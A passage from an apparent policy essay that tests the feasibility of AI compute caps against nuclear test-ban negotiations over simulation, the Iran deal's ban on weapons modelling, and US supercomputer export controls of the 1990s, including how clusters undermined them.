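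The most specific allegation is that China held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 near its Lop Nur site. Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 seismic signal and said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The United States says China muffled the blast by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China denies the allegation and calls it an excuse for American testing.

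The public evidence, set out in Osugi's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), does not settle whether China carried out a nuclear test in 2020. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but could not say what caused them. Its network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Norwegian institute NORSAR put these events at the equivalent of 3 to 15 tonnes and could not rule out small earthquakes. A muffled explosion would have been larger than its signal suggests, so the low estimate does not rule out a Chinese test. But nobody has announced finding radioactive traces, which would be direct evidence of one. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images did not settle the question either.

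If the allegation is true, it suggests that a country with few past tests and very good computers still thought a small explosion was worth a large political risk. That would be strong evidence that simulation is not a full substitute for testing. Based on public information, however, the allegation is only possibly true.

Both governments have kept the question of nuclear testing open. An internal NNSA planning document from February 2026 sets a goal of carrying out the president's testing directive before the end of 2028, according to the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. On 30 September NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled blasts (Singh, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood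 and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

### Biology and chemistry

Like AlphaFold 2, AI models that design molecules or proteins take much less computing to train than frontier language models. Two of the largest biological models are ESM3, a 2024 protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, and Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model trained with about 2 × 10^24. Those are a twentieth and a tenth of what GPT-4 took. Without an exemption, both would exceed the two strictest proposed training limits but fall below all the others.

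Harmful uses may need even less computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers reversed the purpose of an AI system for drug discovery. It proposed thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them absent from official watchlists. The run took under six hours on their company's own server and used far less computing power than the cap in any current proposal.

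The researchers did not make any of the compounds. To turn a candidate into a weapon, somebody still has to produce the substance or grow the organism, test whether it behaves as the model predicted, make enough of it and deliver it. Gupta and Reddie similarly point out that an AI model may answer detailed test questions about chemical ingredients without being able to plan a workable way of making anything from them. Past programmes were short of laboratory skill rather than computing. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons decades before any of these models existed.

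Biology and chemistry resemble the nuclear case in that design is only part of the work and the physical part is often harder. A compute cap is less useful for them, partly because much of the data for training a biological model is public, while nuclear test records are state secrets. A developer may still withhold the riskiest data, as Evo 2's developers did with the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but this restriction works at any level of compute.

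Chemical and biological weapons are also easier to test in secret than nuclear ones. Seismographs in other countries can detect a nuclear test, which is one reason nuclear programmes value simulation. A chemist or biologist can often test a design in an ordinary laboratory without anyone outside noticing. Taking away the computer slows a chemical or biological programme down, but the programme can still test its designs by experiment, as earlier ones did.

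### What a cap would catch

A cap on computing power mainly restricts the programmes that need the most computing, such as training frontier AI and maintaining modern warheads without nuclear tests. It does little to stop anyone from building a first nuclear weapon or a chemical weapon.

Even for nuclear simulation, a limit designed for AI would be very loose. Weapons codes mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and much slower than the arithmetic in AI training. By Nvidia's specification an H100 can do about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 of them without monitoring:

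16 × 34 teraflops ≈ 540 teraflops

That is about 44 times the peak speed of ASCI White, although ASCI White had more memory. A single H100 is well above the one teraflop that officials once thought a three-dimensional model required. The most restrictive AI cap on offer would leave a country with more computing power than the American laboratories had in 2000, but the country would still need to get the codes and test data from elsewhere if it didn't already have them.

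Gupta and Reddie reject the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the compute behind it, which their title calls the "LLM mirage". They note that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. There is also a Chinese dataset for training software to identify radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie propose that regulators test how well a system performs specific dangerous tasks and set hardware limits based on the results.

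Gupta and Reddie's examples are good evidence that small models matter in war, but weaker evidence about mass killing, because a drone that finds tanks is not comparable to a pathogen. The two also define weaponisation as almost anything that gives an advantage in conflict, which would include much ordinary military software. They criticise American export and reporting rules, which officials justified partly by the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That criticism seems right, but it has less force against a cap meant to prevent superintelligence. The cap's proponents chose to limit compute because they expect superintelligence to need a lot of it.

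The weapons laboratories would be a problem for an AI cap because their machines can also train AI models. El Capitan has about 44,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. It could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about 18 days at 30% of peak speed. Exempting such machines from a treaty would leave a large gap, but covering them would mean letting foreign inspectors into some of the most secret computer rooms in the United States.

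A cap that shut down the weapons laboratories' computers could strengthen the case for nuclear testing. American officials can now tell the president that he does not need tests because the laboratories can certify the warheads with the help of simulations. Without the computers, the case for testing would rest on the need to certify warheads as well as on what China and Russia might be doing.

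## Treaties that did and did not ban weapons simulation

Diplomats have debated banning a type of calculation before. In 1996 the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty left weapons simulation legal, largely because the nuclear powers planned to rely on it once they stopped testing. In 2015 Iran agreed not to simulate nuclear explosive devices, as part of the deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Both agreements cover what a state does in its weapons work and set no limit on how fast its computers may be.

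### The word "explosion"

The test ban forbids its parties to set off any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for another purpose, but it does not define an explosion. American negotiators decided early that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble, according to the official US analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. The analysis lists activities that the United States considered lawful, including computer modelling, laser fusion experiments and subcritical experiments. The list also includes designing and producing nuclear weapons, as long as there is no nuclear explosion.

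This freedom was part of a bargain. Until August 1995 the United States wanted to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests with yields of up to four pounds of explosive. France wanted a limit of 100 to 300 tons. Then an American scientific panel called JASON reported that very small tests added little to the reliability of the stockpile, and President Clinton agreed to ban explosions of any size. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes subcritical testing as a reward to the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories for accepting the ban. Subcritical testing was part of the same stockpile stewardship package as the new computers.

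France carried out six more nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996 and said the tests had let it calibrate its computers for simulated testing. It could then give up its demand that small explosions be allowed. Russian officials worried that they could not afford to keep up if the Americans used their laboratories to advance weapons research without testing.

### India's objection

India had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1954. Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, traces how the country became the treaty's main opponent. In 1993 Indian diplomats asked for an "effective and verifiable" ban, implying they would not insist on covering subcritical tests. Their position hardened after May 1995, when the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely without setting a deadline for its five recognised nuclear-weapon states to disarm.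 The NPT forbids all other members to acquire nuclear weapons.

In June 1995 India proposed banning any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material "by chemical explosive or other means". This wording would have covered many laboratory experiments but not simulation, since a calculation releases no nuclear energy. India's demand grew over the following year, and according to Outlook India, the government wanted the word "explosion" removed so that the ban would cover every kind of test, including computer simulation. Indian diplomats said the 1963 partial test ban had driven testing underground, and they did not want the new treaty to drive it into laboratories. In August 1996 they warned that "advanced computer simulation using extensive data relating to previous explosive testing" would help produce a fourth generation of nuclear weapons.

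India reasonably objected that the draft nuclear test-ban treaty banned only explosions. India had tested only one device, in 1974, so it had far less data than the United States for checking simulations, and a ban on explosions alone would restrict it more. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) records that India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said the "technological preferences" of the nuclear-weapon states were shaping the treaty. Pakistan made the same objection, according to the United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), but thought the treaty would still do some good.

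India refused to sign partly because of simulation, but Mistry finds that it objected most strongly to a rule that the treaty would take effect only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. Negotiators wrote that version of the rule after India had said it would not join. India had also just held an election in which the treaty was unpopular.

India began to see the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) differently after it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Kumar (2009) writes in *India and the CTBT* that before joining, the government would need its nuclear scientists to confirm that they could manage with subcritical tests and simulation. If it joined, India would need the treaty's exemption for these methods, which it had attacked in 1996.

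### Why the nuclear powers refused

The nuclear powers said they needed laboratory work to keep their weapons safe and reliable. The Acronym Institute points out that this could mean anything from preventing an accidental detonation to changing a warhead's yield-to-weight ratio. Some American weapons scientists thought a much cheaper programme, which still included computer simulation, would be enough if the United States stopped modifying its warheads.

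Clinton also needed the laboratories' support to get the treaty through the Senate. The Senate rejected it anyway in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48.

A ban on simulation would also have been hard to verify. The treaty provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world to detect the shock waves and radioactive traces of an explosion, and a calculation produces neither. Mistry argues that even a ban on subcritical tests would require round-the-clock observation of test sites or research laboratories, which would be extremely expensive and unacceptable to most governments. India argued that the limits of verification technology should not determine what the treaty prohibited.

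The simplest explanation for why the treaty doesn't ban simulation is that the nuclear powers wanted to continue it. The difficulty of verifying a ban is a good argument against one, but it probably wasn't decisive. The treaty bans explosions of every size, including those too small for its monitoring network to detect reliably. Frank von Hippel, a former White House science official, warned that satellites could hardly tell an underground subcritical experiment from a forbidden test with a tiny yield. The nuclear powers were therefore willing to accept a rule that nobody could fully check. The official US analysis justifies the permitted activities by the needs of the stockpile. It mentions the cost of verification only when explaining why negotiators rejected a separate proposal to ban test preparations.

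India and its allies got a sentence in the treaty's preamble saying that ending explosions would constrain the "development and qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons. Thirteen states had proposed saying that the treaty should end both, but Britain, France and the United States refused. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) lists the treaty as "not in force".

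### Does the 2017 treaty close the gap?

In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Its members promise never to "develop, test, produce, manufacture" or possess nuclear weapons. The treaty does not mention simulation, and lawyers disagree about whether these verbs cover it. *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT* (Evans, 2020) examines "test" and "develop".

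The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans testing, which may include computer simulation. Its first draft copied the wording of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans test explosions, but the negotiators later removed the word "explosion", perhaps because they wanted a wider ban. When Cuba ratified the treaty, it declared that "all forms of testing" were forbidden, including computer simulation. However, Ecuador and Brazil had asked for an explicit ban on simulated tests and did not get one, and Sweden and Mexico had wanted no testing clause at all. Evans concludes that nobody can be certain that "test" covers simulation.

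Evans thinks "develop" is more promising. Ireland said during the negotiations that development included computer-simulated tests, and Austria said that it included research and design. Walter Krutzsch, writing about the same word in the Chemical Weapons Convention, reads it more narrowly, as work at an advanced stage with a recognisable purpose. Evans prefers the view that a state breaks the rule as soon as its research has a military purpose, however early the stage.

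Evans probably has the stronger argument, but the dispute has had little practical effect because the treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### What Iran agreed to

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, reported in 2011 on Iran's past weapons work. According to the Arms Control Association's summary in *Appendix C*, the agency found that Iran had pursued the full range of weapons development before the end of 2003, from acquiring nuclear material to working on a weapon that a missile could eventually carry.

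It was unclear how much of the design work was illegal. Iran had promised under the NPT not to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, and some lawyers think that word covers only the physical construction of a device. The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, dealt with this in Section T of its first annex. According to the European External Action Service's *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, Iran agreed not to engage in:

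- "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices"
- work on systems that set off explosives at several points at once, if they are suitable for a nuclear device
- work on high-speed cameras and X-ray equipment suitable for developing one
- work on neutron sources driven by explosives

Iran could ask a Joint Commission of the deal's eight participants for permission to use the detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear purposes. Oil exploration laboratories, for example, use similar detonators. The clause on computer models has no such exception.

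The clause is broad enough that Iran would break it by acquiring a bomb simulation code, even if nobody ran it. But the text does not define "computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". A weapons code combines calculations of how explosives burn, how metals behave under shock and how neutrons multiply. Scientists use all of these for other purposes, and the deal does not specify when a collection of them becomes a model of a nuclear explosive device.

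Section T also had no expiry date, while the main limits on Iran's nuclear activities were due to ease after 10 to 15 years.

### What the inspectors could ask for

Section T did not require Iran to declare anything or open any site. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in September 2017 that "our tools are limited" and that he did not see in Section T the commitments to declarations or access that other sections contained. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* quotes his remarks.

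The inspectors could still use their general powers, including a procedure in Section Q for places that Iran had not declared:

1. The IAEA gives Iran the grounds for its concern and asks for an explanation.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, it can request access. Iran may suggest another way to settle the matter.
3. If they have not settled it within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission has up to 7 days to advise on what should happen. Five votes out of eight are enough.
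4. Iran has 3 more days to comply.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five votes, enough to outvote Iran, Russia and China. But the process could take 24 days. That delay matters more for a computer model, which somebody can copy to a small drive and delete in minutes, than for uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to remove.

The IAEA published very little about how it used these powers. Albright (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, notes that the agency's quarterly reports did not mention Section T between January 2016 and March 2017. The June 2017 report had one general sentence saying that verification of several sections, including T, "continues". Albright could not tell from this whether inspectors had checked anything or had merely read Iranian scientific papers. The August report repeated the sentence.

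### The dispute over verification

Soon after the deal was announced, Olli Heinonen, who had worked at the IAEA for 27 years, told a congressional hearing that the ban on computer models was "extremely difficult to verify" because there was no easy signature to spot (Sherman, *Former IAEA Official*).

Albright thought Iran should declare the sites and equipment covered by Section T, and that inspectors should visit them, including those on military bases. He believed Iran was probably already failing to meet some of the conditions.

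Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that nobody had made a credible accusation of forbidden work. By his account, the IAEA believed it could do 90 to 95% of its Section T work under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. It could use Section Q for the rest. If Iran refused access, the other parties could start a process leading to "snapback", the return of international sanctions. Blanc expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading. He also opposed a detailed list of forbidden equipment, because Iran could then work just below the limits.

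The Brookings analysis accepts that a declaration would help, but argues that the breadth of the ban already makes violations easier to deal with, because Iran could not claim an innocent purpose for activities that the deal prohibited outright. Any sign of those activities would be a serious breach.

Albright's remedy makes sense for cameras and detonators, which inspectors can count and label. It would help much less with computer models, because a list of Iran's computers would not show which programs people ran on them. Blanc's figure of 90 to 95% is the share of the work under all of Section T that inspectors had the powers to do, so it doesn't measure their chance of finding a hidden program.

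Both defences of the deal rely on intelligence agencies to find the first clue. Heinonen was right that inspectors were unlikely to discover a secret simulation on their own, but Blanc and the Brookings analysis were also right that inspectors could follow up a good tip.

### The later allegations

The most detailed public accusation came in September 2024 from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that Albright heads. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) surveyed several hundred recent Iranian academic publications and examined 157 of them closely. It concluded that Iran was "likely violating" the ban on modelling by spreading weapons research among universities under civilian cover.

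Iranian scientists have reportedly modified open-source codes, added experimental results to them and worked with supercomputers. A defence ministry spokesman said in 2024 that SPND, a defence research organisation that grew out of Iran's earlier weapons programme, had contracts with 100 universities.

This is good evidence that Iran has people who could help to write a weapons code, but weaker evidence that they have written one. The researchers deliberately selected 157 papers that discussed technology related to weapons, and they describe the modelling as "potentially relevant". Much of the modelling concerns materials and reactions that also have civilian uses, so it could be ordinary physics or a cover for weapons work. To show a breach of the clause, an accuser would need something more specific, such as a model of a complete device or instructions from a weapons official.

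By then the deal was already breaking down. President Trump had taken the United States out of it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the enrichment limits the following year. The American withdrawal weakened Section T because Iran was already suffering much of the punishment meant to deter a breach, and because the Western members of the Joint Commission no longer had five votes.

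Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and UN sanctions returned in September. The three European countries objected mainly to Iran's enriched uranium and the inspectors' loss of access, so it remains unknown whether evidence of a forbidden computer model would have been enough to restore sanctions. In October, Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

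### The value of a ban that nobody can observe

Suppose a defector had left Iran in 2017 with a recently written program for simulating a nuclear bomb. Without Section T, Iran could have argued that a calculation was not "manufacture", and other governments would have had to show that Iran intended to build a weapon. Under Section T, they could have proved a breach by showing only that the program was real, that it simulated a nuclear device and that it belonged to Iran. The ban might also have discouraged the work a little, since each additional programmer could expose it.

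The test ban permits simulations, so leaked evidence of American or Russian ones would have no such effect, even if the treaty were in force.

A cap on AI training should be easier to verify than the ban on weapons simulation in Section T of the Iran nuclear deal, because frontier training needs far more hardware than a useful weapons simulation. Small experiments with AI algorithms are closer to weapons simulations in the hardware they need. A treaty that also banned these experiments would have to rely heavily on leaks and informants, and on governments still willing to act on what they learned.

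## The supercomputer export limits of the Cold War and the 1990s

While diplomats argued over whether a test ban should cover simulation, the United States was already trying to restrict simulation by limiting how fast a computer American companies could sell abroad without a licence. These export limits are the closest precedent for a compute cap. They worked fairly well while supercomputers were rare, but by 2000 a buyer could get round them by wiring ordinary computers together.

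### Controls during the Cold War

The United States and its allies coordinated their technology controls through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 to keep advanced goods from the Soviet bloc. Any member could veto another's sale. Supercomputers became an issue in the mid-1970s, when the American company Cray Research began selling them. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), Japan learned to build them in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control sales to other countries too, including non-Communist ones.

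A licence could come with conditions, known as safeguards. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes them. The exporter or the buyer might have to inspect the computer's logs and output and limit who could use it. The buyer might also have to let American officials or the manufacturer's staff check the programs on the machine on short notice, or monitor it electronically from a distance.

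Johnston judges that the controls were effective until the mid-to-late 1980s. Manufacturers made few of the early machines, which were large and needed a lot of support from the seller. A government that acquired one secretly would have struggled to keep it running.

The controls could also delay a buyer who eventually found another way to get a computer. In 1990 Cray asked for permission to sell a supercomputer to India. The deal collapsed in 1993, by which time India had built its own machine and was offering it for sale. American business groups called this a failure of the licensing system. Supporters of the controls replied that the wait had held back India's nuclear weapons work. The supporters have the better argument if the aim was delay, although Johnston gives no evidence that Indian bomb designers were waiting for that computer.

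### Country tiers and a rising limit

In 1991 the Commerce Department began to measure computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating depends almost entirely on the clock speed of the processors. It leaves out how quickly a machine fetches data from memory and how its parts are connected. By 1997 experts thought a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

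In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers based on their weapons programmes, export controls, membership of non-proliferation agreements, relations with the United States, licensing history and any UN sanctions against them.

- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Exporters needed no licence for any computer.
- Tier 2 included Latin America, South Korea and much of South-East Asia. Exporters needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS, and the government could require safeguards above 20,000.
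- Tier 3 included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and above 7,000 for civilian ones. Safeguards could apply above 10,000.
- Tier 4 included Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which could buy practically nothing.

The limits kept rising. The table combines figures from both GAO reports on the subject, congressional testimony, and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The first two limits are the general threshold for a supercomputer, and those from 1996 onwards apply to tier 3.

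| Date announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Ordinary computers at about that time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | workstations reached the limit by 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | – |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | a desktop PC of 1998: about 400 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | a new mass-produced chip: about 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | – |
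| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | the fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | a new four-chip computer: about 24,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | a desktop PC of 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 |

The administration announced a limit of 2,000 MTOPS in the autumn of 1993. Japan objected, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lobbied for a lower number, so the limit dropped to 1,500 in February 1994, the only time it was lowered.

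Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose about 970-fold, doubling roughly once a year. If chips followed the usual rule of thumb and doubled in speed every eighteen months, they became only about 100 times faster over that decade. The limit rose faster than chip speeds because companies were also putting more chips into each machine.

Officials set the later limits by asking manufacturers what they were about to sell. In August 2000, officials expected a 26,000-MTOPS computer to be widely available early the next year, and set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the performance of a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

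### A floor and a ceiling

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study that Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University wrote for the Commerce and Defense Departments. Its method is still useful for thinking about compute caps. A sensible limit on computer speed lies between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed below which controls fail because the machines are too common, and the ceiling is the speed needed for the applications worth protecting. If the floor rises above the speed an application needs, export controls can no longer protect that application.

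Six things determined the floor: a computer's power, how easily its owner could upgrade it, its size, the number of units sold, whether companies sold it through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. The paper called a computer uncontrollable when tracking it would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. It put this point at about two years after a model went on sale, when the first owners began to replace their machines and the manufacturer lost track of the old ones. Tracking could become difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units.

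The estimated floor for enforceable export limits was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and was expected to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American military applications ran on machines rated at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. The administration's limits of 7,000 and 10,000 were consistent with these figures. Its limit of 2,000 for military users in tier 3 was well below the floor, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at it.

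The later limits soon rose above the speeds that the military applications needed. The list that McLoughlin and Fergusson compiled from the Stanford work puts nuclear blast simulation at about 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS, three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons at 46,000 to 76,000, and the processing of signals from towed sonar arrays above 120,000. The limit passed the first by August 2000, the second in January 2001 and the last a year later. An American company could then sell most Russian or Chinese buyers a computer fast enough for everything on the list without a licence.

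The list probably overstates the speeds required, because it records the computers that American scientists happened to use. The designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray of only 958 MTOPS. No export limit could have been low enough to stop a country from building a first, simple nuclear weapon, because that required only personal computers, as the Energy Department concluded in 1998.

### The auditors' objections

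In September 1998 GAO criticised the Stanford study for presenting no evidence that computers below its floor were uncontrollable and for not calculating what it would cost to control them. The study also left out an assessment the government had asked for of how well countries such as China could use fast computers for military purposes. The government then relaxed the limits without doing that assessment itself.

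GAO also found that American companies dominated the supercomputer market and that their main rivals were three Japanese firms. Russia had reportedly never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy faster machines elsewhere without restrictions.

Goodman responded to the second criticism by saying that he could not assess other countries' abilities because the US government did not collect the information systematically. He and his co-authors had recommended in 1995 that it do so, and they repeated the complaint in their 1998 follow-up study.

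William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the study at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, published as *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He said the authors were not allowed to print a good deal of sales data that companies had given them in confidence. He thought the auditors were probably right about foreign suppliers but had asked the wrong question, because a Chinese laboratory did not need a Chinese or Japanese rival to IBM. It could buy a used American machine in Europe, where some governments did not enforce American rules on resale, or buy chips and assemble a computer itself.

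Reinsch supported this with rough sales figures. Companies had sold millions of computers of up to 400 MTOPS, thousands between 1,000 and 5,000, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and hundreds above that. He did not believe the government could keep a well-funded weapons laboratory from secretly obtaining a computer much below 10,000 MTOPS.

Reinsch had reasons to favour looser controls, because his department also promoted exports and computer makers earned about half their revenue abroad. The auditors were right that nobody had shown where the floor was. But in their next report they agreed with the Stanford study on the main point, that controls on individual machines were failing.

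### American computers in weapons laboratories

In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had acquired several American supercomputers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. He boasted that they were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence. Press reports put their speed at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military users but within the limit for civilian ones.

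The company said its customer had told it the computers were for environmental science. Its chief executive called the sale a serious error of judgement and said the firm had not known the customer was a weapons laboratory. The firm could have found this out because, as Johnston notes, a Commerce Department directory of Russian defence businesses listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the institute's website mentioned nuclear explosives.

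Another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained IBM computers after Washington had refused to license such sales. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 machines and GAO counts 17. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiations it settled for having them transferred to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

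In China, a military research institute in Changsha obtained a Sun Microsystems computer through a distributor in Hong Kong. The machine went back to the United States in November 1997. Chinese buyers also reportedly bought hundreds of machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit, and added circuit boards to make them faster. Government agencies gave GAO no evidence of illegal upgrades when it asked, so it is unclear how common they were.

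These sales followed a 1996 rule change that left exporters to decide whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian, and therefore whether they needed a licence. The government approved 395 export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. American companies sent 77 supercomputers to China between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. Gary Milhollin, a critic of the policy, told Congress that an exporter now "makes money if it closes its eyes and holds its nose".

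He also said that the government would probably not have known about the Chelyabinsk sales if Mikhailov had not bragged about them. That is a worrying precedent for a compute cap, because expensive machines sold by a well-known company still reached one of the places the rules were most clearly meant to exclude.

Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to tell the Commerce Department about every planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of several agencies objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

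### Checks after shipment

The same law required the Commerce Department to visit every such computer after delivery. Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that his staff had made about 66 visits in tier 3 countries by September 1998, and that all but one had turned out well. He disliked having to visit every machine, including those a manufacturer's engineer had repaired a few weeks earlier. A six-week trip to see 20 computers might cost $30,000 to $40,000.

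By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 visits, some to computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence. By Reinsch's figures, clearing it would have cost at most about $1.4 million in travel. That is small compared with the computer trade, so staff shortages and difficulty getting access probably contributed more to the backlog than travel costs did.

China allowed no visits by American inspectors until June 1998. Under an agreement made that month, American officials needed the Chinese government's permission to visit and had to be accompanied. In 2002 a Commerce official testified that the Chinese authorities had still denied access to some advanced computers with possible military uses. Britain, France and Germany did not admit American inspectors, but did the checks themselves and passed on the results.

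Visiting officials could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but they usually could not tell how it was being used. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a computer's use was easy to hide and that the visitors had no special training in computers. An expert could find out by examining the data on the machine, but this was expensive and intrusive.

Licence conditions were meant to fill this gap, but the Commerce Department had stopped reading computer logs, if it had ever read them. It made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and regarded the safeguards as the exporter's responsibility. Because the government hardly tried close monitoring, the safeguards provide little evidence about whether it can work.

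### Clusters of ordinary computers

The most important failure was that the export limits applied to one machine at a time, so a buyer could lawfully import many machines below the limit and connect them into a cluster.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, while the limit for a single computer was 28,000. Twenty of the fastest mass-market chips of August 2000 had a combined theoretical performance of 70,000 MTOPS, but a cluster performs below its theoretical total because the machines lose time passing results to one another. Even so, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that a cluster could perform up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that connecting the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost.

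The software was free or widely available, and universities around the world taught students to use it. Running a cluster was harder than building one because, without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The laboratory thought this would trouble India and China less than the United States, because both countries had plenty of skilled people at low wages. One Indian computing centre was advertising its own cluster design even though the centre was on an American list of buyers linked to weapons programmes.

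Buyers still wanted traditional supercomputers for problems that cannbe split into parts for separate machines to solve at once, and for some battlefield uses that need an answer faster than a cluster can give it. Industry experts put this market at about 300 machines a year. Controls on this small group could still have worked, because the machines had kept the features that made controls effective in the early 1980s.

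Experts suggested a dozen changes to the system. One was to rate each computer at the highest speed its owner could reach by adding chips, which would have covered upgrades but not clusters. Another was to restrict the networking equipment that joins computers, but companies in many countries made it cheaply. Officials also considered attaching tags to monitor machines remotely, but they expected owners to tamper with the tags and doubted they could tell from a distance what a computer was working on. The Commerce Department did not assess most of these ideas.

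The government could have foreseen this. A classified government study had predicted in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century, and the Stanford researchers had warned about clusters in 1995.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington research institute had all recommended dropping MTOPS. In December 2005 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that took over from CoCom in 1996, approved a replacement measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States adopted it in April 2006.

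APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision that most scientific simulation uses. The calculation takes each processor's peak speed in teraflops, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

APP = 0.9 × (total speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (total speed of other processors)

A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, as the chips in traditional supercomputers did. The answer is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT. Take a computer with 500 ordinary processors, each capable of 6 billion operations a second. Their total speed is 3 teraflops:

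0.3 × 3 = 0.9 WT

This machine is over the limit, but with 400 processors it would be just under, at 0.72 WT. With 500 vector processors, it would come to 2.7 WT. The weights therefore put the tightest limit on the machines that a cluster was least able to replace.

The new measure was better suited to simulation, but buyers could still get around the limit by clustering machines that were each below 0.75 WT. The limit also became outdated quickly. A single H100 AI chip, which runs at 34 teraflops and counts as an ordinary processor, scores 10.2 WT, nearly 14 times the 2006 limit for an entire computer.

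APP would also be a poor measure for an AI cap because it ignores the lower-precision arithmetic used in AI training. A chip that did no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero, however good it was at training models. Any unit that negotiators choose will reflect one kind of work, and manufacturers can design chips to score low on it.

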